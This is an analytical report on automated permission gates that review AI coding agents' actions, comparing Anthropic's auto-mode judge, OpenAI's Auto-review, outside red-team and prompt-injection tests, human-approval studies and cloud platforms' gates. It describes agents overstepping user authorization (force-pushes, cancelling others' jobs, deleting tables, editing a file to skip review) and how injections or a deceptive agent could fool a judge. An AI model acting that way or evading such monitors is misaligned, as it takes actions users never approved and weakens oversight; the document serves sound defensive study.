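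In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but counted something the user had said as permission. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the history on the server. The user never agreed to lose that history. In other cases, the judge treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one.

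Santos-Grueiro's review of security advisories found the same problem in most cases.

Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the judge's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. The current rules require the user's message to describe the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The launch version already had a similar rule, so stating the rule clearly doesn't ensure that the judge applies it correctly.

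Anthropic has since instructed the judge to block data leaks even if the user asks for them, and companies can add other actions to block in the same way. A user who wants one of these actions must run it personally or leave auto mode. The judge must still recognize the action as a leak, so a company that wants a firmer limit can use a fixed rule that blocks the action before it reaches the judge.

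### Most blocks may be mistakes

A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but acceptable calls greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Assume that 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous. Then 10,000 calls include 10 dangerous and 9,990 acceptable ones, and the launch rates give:

- false blocks: 0.4% × 9,990 ≈ 40
- correct blocks: 83% × 10 ≈ 8
- misses: 17% × 10 ≈ 2

Of the 48 blocks, 40 are mistakes. This result depends heavily on the base rate of 1 in 1,000, which is assumed rather than measured.

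| Assumed share of dangerous calls | Correct blocks | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 98% |

The same calculation helps explain why Anthropic added the second stage. At 1 dangerous call in 1,000, the filter alone would produce about 849 false blocks and 0.7 misses. The second stage removes about 800 of the false blocks but adds about one miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed call does. An unwanted force-push may waste an hour, but deleting a production database could do far more damage than 800 retries.

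The calculation combines a false-block rate from one set of actions with a miss rate from another, so it's only a rough guide. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistakes.

### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, and all users had access by July. In August, Anthropic began making it the default for individual and team subscriptions, citing a study of 1,053 paid testers among other evidence. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Exceptions include organizations with special settings for US health-privacy law and users who have chosen another default. Runs started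 from a script normally begin in manual mode.

The judge has also changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch to Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic's servers conduct the review in many sessions. The launch error rates therefore describe an earlier version, and any new figures would soon be out of date because the product changes quickly. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, counted 41 new pages and 29 removed ones in Anthropic's online documentation between late August and mid-November.

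Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex runs the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The agent can work freely inside the sandbox but must request approval before doing anything outside it. OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 to answer those requests in place of the user.

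OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, lists the requests that trigger a review:

- a shell command that needs to run outside the sandbox
- a network request that the sandbox blocks
- a file edit outside the permitted folders
- a call to an outside tool that requires approval
- a visit to a new website in the browser

The judge is a separate Codex agent. It receives the proposed action and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the acting agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the acting agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts with read-only tools, though it rarely does.

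Auto-review can therefore check facts that auto mode's judge might never receive, such as the owner of a job, as shown in an earlier search result. But auto-review's judge also has to read text that may contain planted instructions or the agent's own excuses.

After a denial, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer method or ask the user. It stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the judge reviews it again and may still refuse if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

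In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI's researchers illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

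In manual mode, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted the user. With Auto-review, three did, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop about 200 times less often. This reduction measures convenience rather than safety, because a judge that approved everything would never stop a session.

The approval rate of about 99% has the same weakness. OpenAI compared the judge's verdicts with requests that users had approved, but users approve nearly everything, including some requests they should have refused.

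Block rates also depend on which actions are in the denominator. Auto-review denied about 1% of the requests it reviewed, but only 0.07% of all actions. Anthropic does not make clear whether its 10,000 calls included actions exempt from review. If they did, the false-block rate among calls that reached the judge was higher than 0.4%.

#### OpenAI's danger evaluations

Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions for a good safety test, so OpenAI also used synthetic cases.

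| Evaluation | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections aimed at running remote code, leaking secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench, hard cases | 96.1% |

The 99.3% figure leaves out some types of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the share caught fell to 90.2%. They consider most of the additional misses too minor to need blocking, a judgment that outsiders would have to check. The MonitoringBench score counts a run as caught if the judge would reject any action in it. A run could therefore count as caught even if the judge approved a harmful action before rejecting a later one.

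OpenAI's miss rate of 9.7% on overreach isn't comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI used synthetic cases, Anthropic used real ones, and the judges had different information.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead the judge, and they don't expect such a system to offer guarantees. They add that an agent with hidden aims could present a harmful request as harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the judge reviews nothing. Complete mediation here covers at most the sandbox's boundary, so the agent can ruin any file it is allowed to edit.

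### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Anthropic also gave outside organizations access to auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the judge more context and stricter rules about data. Apollo then tested the revised judge on attacks that Anthropic had not received.

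On those attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld attacks are better evidence because developers can easily improve a judge on examples they have studied. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes also increased false blocks. It stresses that the 7% applies to deliberately malicious attacks and isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

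Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Auto-review on prompt injections. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios without showing them to Anthropic and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per configuration.

| Agent | Successful attacks without a gate | Successful attacks with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

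None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But these models had resisted almost all of the attacks without a gate, which left the judge few attacks to block, so the result is better evidence about the models than about auto mode. For Codex, where many more attacks got past the agent, adding Auto-review and the sandbox cut the success rate by about two-thirds.

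The number of scenarios also limits how much a result of zero successes can show. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. If the ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, there would effectively be only 72 attempts, and the limit would rise to about 4%.

Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the comparison. It also used its own browser connection, which lacked safeguards built into both companies' browser products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change the results.

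Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, wants more independent confirmation before concluding that Anthropic has solved the problem. Outside researchers have since reported successful attacks on auto mode.

### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently of Anthropic and found a miss rate of 81.0%. They wrote 128 requests for four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The user's general aim was always clear, but many requests left the exact target or scope vague.

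For example, the user might write, "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Several jobs in the system have similar names, and some belong to other people. A fixed rule defines the authorized jobs by the ticket number, the owner and the part of the system that the user mentioned. Canceling any other job counts as unsafe.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as the agent, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus labeled each action by comparing it with the rule, and a person who rechecked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

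| Actions | Unsafe actions let through | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the judge reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The file edits show a failure of complete mediation. The simulated system kept its list of stored objects in a file inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the normal command for deleting an object, it often edited the list directly with the tool it had. It wasn't trying to evade the gate, but auto mode exempts such edits, so the judge never reviewed them.

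In many real systems, editing a local list wouldn't delete anything. But some companies manage servers through configuration files, and changing one can have large effects once another program applies the change. Version control helps only if someone inspects the change before then.

The judge also missed most of the unsafe actions it did review. Ji and colleagues suggest that it reacts to signs of a broad operation, such as a command with many targets, without checking whether each target is authorized. It couldn't have checked ownership reliably because it didn't receive the results of the agent's searches. When the request concerned a high-risk part of the system, the judge blocked more unsafe actions, but its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

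The gate made little difference to the final outcomes. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without it and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks. Most of the improvement came from service restarts, where the judge stopped some unauthorized changes to production systems.

Ji and colleagues tested the version of auto mode available in April, running each request once with one model and simulated commands. The agent sometimes retried blocked commands one by one, which inflated the count of false blocks.

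### Why 17% and 81% can both be true

A miss rate depends on which dangerous actions are tested. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, where someone had noticed the overreach. Ji and colleagues designed their requests so that authorized and unauthorized targets would look alike. The unreviewed file edits explain only a small part of the difference between the two miss rates, since Ji and colleagues' rate was still 70.3% without them.

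A simple model shows how one judge can produce both results. Suppose it misses 10% of clear cases and 80% of borderline ones. If h is the share of dangerous actions that are borderline, the overall miss rate is

h × 80% + (1 − h) × 10%

The result is 17% when 10% of the dangerous actions are borderline, and 80% when all of them are. These component rates are invented, and the real difference also reflects how each team defined an unsafe action. Ji and colleagues counted any departure from their rule as unsafe, even if a real user might not have minded.

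Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly. A company would learn more by checking how often its employees make vague requests in systems where a near-match for the intended target belongs to someone else. If they often do, its own rate is probably worse than 17%.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

Both of these miss rates concern what the user authorized. A judge can also fail because it can't tell what a command will do. "make clean" normally removes temporary files, but a file in the project defines what it does, so it could delete the source code instead.

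In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode's design on this problem. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also used SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks with other kinds of harm.

Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the system with the network turned off. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A judge model then compares this record with the user's request. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

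| Gate inside Claude Code | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge in both rows. The comparison therefore tests auto mode's rules and structure, not the Claude models that Anthropic uses. The percentages include tasks in which the agent avoided the harm by itself, so they are not miss rates.

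In one case, the user asked the agent to run a database migration, and the agent's command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the judge blocked it. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

The report mainly helped the judge tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. In Wu and colleagues' own test program, a judge with the full conversation but no report blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% when it had the report. Asking the judge's model to predict the effects reduced harm about as much as observing them, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

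Caper can restore files in its isolated copy, but it must stop or simulate any action that would have effects outside it, such as a payment or an email. A malicious program might also behave well in the copy and cause harm later. Neither set of tasks included attackers who adapted to Caper.

Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of the comparison. In its default sandbox, it reviews only requests to leave the workspace, and most of the harms in their tasks happened inside the workspace.

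## Comparisons with human approval

The error rates of the judges in Claude Code and Codex are most informative when compared with what users catch. A permission prompt protects a user only if the user reads it. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it cited a controlled study in which it had tested how well people read these prompts.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

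The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's judge blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the judge alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6. The other cells are calculated by subtraction.

| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the judge let through. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the judge's, so the commands the judge missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Using the testers as a second check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

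The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who answer many harmless prompts stop reading them. But fatigue can explain only part of the testers' low block rate, because they approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who approved prompts quickly from the start.

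### Which way the design could bias the result

| Feature of the study | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic commissioned a test of its own product | Favors the judge, if it influenced the choice of commands or of results to publish |
| The testers had no stake in the code | Lowers the human rate |
| The testers knew someone was evaluating them | Could raise the human rate |
| The commands were clearly dangerous | Raises both rates, and probably favors the judge |
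| Anthropic didn't compare false blocks | Favors whichever side blocks more |

This comparison probably favors the judge because the dangerous actions in it are clearly dangerous. The judge missed 11% of them, but its launch version missed 17% of real overreaching actions. Users also have an advantage in spotting overreach because they know what they meant.

The lack of data on false blocks probably matters little here, because neither the judge nor users block many actions. The judge's false-block rate was 0.4% at launch, and users reject only about 3% of all prompts.

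The testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the judge. These biases are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, at least when the dangers are obvious and people are working through routine prompts. But they make 13.6% a poor estimate of what developers would catch when protecting their own production database.

### Approvals and allow-rules in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported when it introduced auto mode. The high rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they're better at spotting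 danger in plans than in permission prompts.

Many users avoid the prompts, so without a judge their agents' actions would often go unchecked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with very broad rules could be about 48% or about 24%. 62% had used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

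Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

This comparison covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates for each mode. A difference in those rates could reverse the result. For example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, manual approval would have about 6 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 and auto mode about 7. Users also chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for riskier work, auto mode would look safer than it is.

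### Independent evidence

People did much better in an independently funded experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request.

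| How the system handled permissions | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Participants decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participants set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Several differences could explain why these rates are so far above 13.6%. The session was short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of scope. Some of the overreach was also mild. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and a real user might welcome that call. The experiment doesn't compare a judge with people, because the model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants.

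The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask", which only postpones the decision, for 114 of 140 rules. When they were later asked about 199 overreaching actions, they approved 133. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked only overreaching actions, but just 10 of 35 participants chose it.

Programmers say they don't always read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

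*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was similar, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was higher among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among the others (43%). Both surveys rely on volunteers' own reports, so they can't show how many dangerous actions these people would catch.

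People who examine an agent's work can miss faults. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failed tasks, they were confident that the code met the requirements. Participants reviewed finished code rather than proposed actions, but the result suggests that a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that an action is safe.

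Psychologists found similar limits long before AI agents existed. Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a paper on reviewers of AI-written code, cites the "cry-wolf effect", in which repeated false alarms weaken people's response to alarms. In the 1980s, Bainbridge pointed out that automation turns workers into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of agents' code approved more over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. This looks like habit, though it may also have been reasonable if some reviewers had learned that the code was usually good.

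### How to put an escalated decision to a person

This evidence favors escalating fewer, larger and better-explained decisions.

A gate can reduce the number of approval prompts by settling clear cases itself. The $250 refund exceeds the $180 still available, so the gate doesn't need to ask anyone. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, and each routine escalation uses some of it. In the same paper, reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were risky, so a company should write down what deserves escalation. Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, and Yan's participants blocked no more overreach with 10 prompts than with 18.

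A person could approve a whole plan instead of twenty separate commands. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four forms of supervision with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based supervision, but participants didn't get correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a plan can't catch a wrong argument in a later tool call. The gate must therefore still compare each action with the approved plan and recheck the facts when the action is committed.

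A good explanation describes the effect, which the command alone may not reveal. In the 290 reports of file damage that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines, prompts that hid the effects contributed to 31. Suppose the refund agent now proposes paying out the remaining $180, but the shop has no record of a second return. A useful request for approval might contain:

| Part of the request | What the reviewer sees |
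|---|---|
| Effect | $180 goes to the customer's card, and the shop can't recall it |
| Facts | The customer paid $480 and has received $300; no second return is on record |
| Reason for escalation | The policy requires a recorded return |
| Choices | Refuse, ask the customer for proof, or approve and give a reason |
| If nobody answers | The refund stays on hold |

The facts should come from the order records. If the agent writes the summary, it can leave out what matters, as in the insurance file where three exceptions became "one material issue".

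A better interface doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. A company therefore needs to test its reviewers as well as its gate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting seriously wrong proposals, which the system stops before they have any effect. Anthropic's study used much the same method, which a company could repeat regularly with its own staff.

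### The case for careful review of high-stakes changes

An engineer who sets aside time to review one database migration can review it more carefully than a tester clicking through dozens of prompts. The engineer may also know that a colleague is using the database tonight, or that "clean up" meant only the test copy. Anthropic accepts this distinction, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

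The cost of a mistake also matters. Suppose 1 production change in 1,000 would cause $1 million of damage, the judge misses 17% of these, and a careful reviewer catches half of what the judge misses. The review then prevents an average loss of

0.001 × 17% × 50% × $1,000,000 = $85

per change, which could pay for a short review. If the possible damage is only $1,000, the benefit falls to 8.5 cents. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the reviewer being careful. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of what the judge missed, and at that rate the $85 shrinks to about $9.

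Skill and time seem to help people fix faults. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups were small. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. High stakes don't guarantee close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

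Some users of auto mode still review certain work themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who turns auto mode off when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. It also describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, and they include no error rates. Turning auto mode off also removes the judge, which blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. For production changes, a company could require approval from both the judge and a person.

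## Published designs: what platforms, draft standards and law specify

Companies can use an existing gate instead of building their own. Google and Amazon offer gates for agents that run on their cloud platforms, and GitLab has one for the agents in its software-development platform. Their documentation explains what each gate checks and how to set it up, but gives no false-block or miss rates. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of these rates for the judges in their coding agents.

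### Google's judge outside the agent

Google's semantic governance policies are company rules in ordinary English, which a judge model applies to each tool call that an agent proposes. The service is still a preview, which means that Google has opened it to customers before general release. Google Cloud describes the process:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call. A proxy called Agent Gateway intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent's program.
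2. The gateway looks up the rules for this agent and sends them to a policy engine, along with the proposed call and the conversation.
3. The judge model checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it obeys the rules.
4. If the call passes both checks, the response continues to the agent. Otherwise, the engine replaces the call with a denial and a reason.

The engine can only allow or deny. A company that wants a person to decide doubtful cases has to arrange that separately.

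Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. The agent can search the shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that quarterly results may go only to example.com addresses until the earnings release.

| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the company's controller | Allow | The call passes both checks |
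| Email an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Deny | The rule forbids these recipients |
| Delete the drafts in the Forecasts folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | Deny | The user didn't ask for a deletion |

A permission check would pass all three calls, because the agent may send email and delete drafts. A fixed rule could compare the investor's address with an approved domain, but it couldn't detect whether the email contained unreleased results. Checking the deletion requires no company rule, because the check against the user's request is on by default.

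Google chose these cases to explain the product, so they don't show how often its judge is right. In Jing and colleagues' tests, other judges ranged from making no errors to doing no better than guessing.

Google recommends a trial in "dry run" mode before enforcement because a language model's verdicts may vary. In this mode, the engine judges and logs every call but blocks none, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*. A company could use the log to estimate the error rates, which Google doesn't publish.

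The engine also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them, so developers have to turn streaming off. The gateway sends a model request to the engine only when the request's web address matches an entry in a configured list. If a developer adds a model service without listing its address, the engine doesn't check that model's calls. Google's sample configuration is fail-closed when the gateway can't get an answer from the engine, but this doesn't cover calls that the gateway never sends to the engine.

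#### What counts as an approval

Google's judge bases its decision on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. It doesn't look up the earnings release date, so the company has to put the date in the agent's instructions and update it if it changes.

In another, more serious example from the Google Cloud documentation, a rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's explicit approval. When a user asks the agent to start one, the judge finds no approval in the conversation and denies the call. The user then writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the call.

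Google presents this as a compliant action, but nobody has checked with the vice president. The user can satisfy the rule by typing a sentence, even though the rule is meant to restrain the user. Santos-Grueiro's CXI avoids this by accepting approvals only from the company's records. A company using Google's service could put a similar check in the campaign tool.

### Amazon's fixed rules

Amazon's gate is called Policy in AgentCore. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release in March 2026. A gateway intercepts the agent's tool calls and checks them against rules written in Cedar, an access-control language. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, developers can also describe a rule in English and have the service translate it into Cedar. The service then uses automated reasoning to check for rules that are too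 permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy.

Google's judge interprets the English rule at every call, while Amazon's service translates it once into code that a developer can read before turning it on.

The code can still differ from the intended rule. In an example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the code tests `context.input.amount < 500`. The gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500 every time, so a single test at that amount would expose the mistake. A judge model that errs only occasionally might pass the same test.

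Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. If the rule writer forgot to cover a "StoreCredit" tool, AgentSpec would let calls to it run unchecked, while Cedar would deny them.

#### Rules about earlier calls

An ordinary Cedar rule applies to one request at a time. Amazon has since released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to earlier calls. For example, a Dogwood rule can require a previous approval or keep a running total under a limit.

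InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an easy mistake in such rules. Suppose a rule caps total transfers at $5,000, and an agent proposes three $2,000 transfers before any has finished.

| Transfer | Total of completed transfers | Total of requested transfers, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0: allow | $2,000: allow |
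| Second | $0: allow | $4,000: allow |
| Third | $0: allow | $6,000: deny |

A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all $6,000 through. The author fixes this by changing one word so that the rule adds up requests instead. The new rule may be too strict, because a transfer that the bank later rejects would presumably still count toward the limit.

Dogwood has other drawbacks. Amazon's tools for formally analyzing Cedar rules don't support conditions on earlier calls, so a company that uses such conditions can be less sure what its rules permit. The gate also tracks calls only within one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count. If the company changes one of these rules, open sessions end and the sessions that replace them start with an empty history. No rule can take into account calls made more than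 24 hours earlier.

These limits work better for capping a single conversation than for capping a company's daily payments. They also don't suit the rule about the $180 still refundable on an order, because an employee or another agent may have issued a refund outside the session. That figure still has to come from the payment records.

### GitLab's read, write and delete

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature that groups tools by whether they read, write or delete. Administrators can let each tool run without approval, require the user's approval, or hide the tool from the agent. By default, tools that read run without approval, and tools that write or delete require it.

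This is mostly a permission check, with an escalation for some tools. The gate checks the tool's category and the user's role but not the arguments, so it treats a harmless change and a disastrous one the same way if both use the same tool. The user has to tell the two changes apart from the tool's name and a description of the action, which Anthropic's testers usually failed to do.

GitLab's documentation contradicts itself about tools for which nobody has set a rule. One passage says they follow the default table, which requires approval for writing and deleting. Another says they default to "Always Allow". A company should therefore set the mode of every tool that can write or delete, and test the setting. The documentation does specify that the agent receives no tools if the service persistently can't work out the rules.

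### The Agent Action Decision Protocol

Each of these gates has its own format for requests and verdicts. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) proposes a common one. The August 2026 text is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Saha, an independent author, wrote it as an individual draft and hopes it will become a standard. Publication as an Internet-Draft doesn't mean that the IETF endorses it, and the draft's notice describes such documents as "work in progress". A revised version followed in September and expires in March 2027.

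#### Why a standing permission isn't enough

Many services grant access through a token, a digital pass that they issue before the agent uses it. The token shows that an agent may make payments, but it doesn't record what has happened since. Suppose an agent may pay out €10,000 a day. It has spent €7,000, and a transfer of €2,000 has permission to run but hasn't finished. The agent now proposes paying €1,500. With x for the new payment, the rule is

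spent + reserved + x ≤ limit

The left side is 7,000 + 2,000 + 1,500 = €10,500, so the gate must refuse. This morning's token is still valid, but it contains neither the amount spent nor the live reservation. Other payment tools may draw on the same budget, and a token for one tool wouldn't show what the others spent.

A pending approval has the same problem because a manager may grant it, refuse it or let it lapse after the service issues the token. Saha argues that a token can't carry such facts unless the service issuing it also becomes a decision-maker. This is close to true by definition, since a service that checked the budget before issuing each token would be running an admissibility check.

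#### How the protocol works

The protocol separates the service that decides from the component that acts:

1. The acting component sends the proposed action with its arguments.
2. The decision service checks the emergency stop first, then the rules and budgets. If it permits the action, it reserves the money and records the permit before replying.
3. The component performs the action.
4. It reports the outcome exactly once, as a success, a failure, a timeout or an action not attempted.

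If the action needs approval, the service returns "propose" and gives the request an approval number. After a manager approves, the service evaluates the action again under a new request. The approval has a deadline and covers one action. An emergency stop triggered in the meantime still blocks the action.

Unlike Google's service, the protocol's decision service may not use the agent's explanation to decide, though it does record it. In the September version, Saha extends this rule to evidence. The service may rely on a reference to an approval that it can verify itself, but not on a claim in the request, so the user's sentence about the vice president would not be enough.

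#### Gaps in the draft

An agent could use up a budget by requesting permits and never acting on them. To prevent this, the draft requires the service to release a reservation if a permit's deadline passes without a report. But money may have moved even if no report arrives. If the €2,000 transfer succeeds but the component crashes before reporting it, the service returns €2,000 to the budget. The agent could then pay out €12,000 in a day with a €10,000 limit. It would be safer to keep the reservation until someone had checked with the bank.

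The draft's summary also states that no irreversible action will run autonomously, but the detailed rule applies that limit only to actions in the "auto" class. Actions in a second class, "auto_capped", may run automatically within a budget, and the draft doesn't require them to be reversible. Payments could easily fall into that class.

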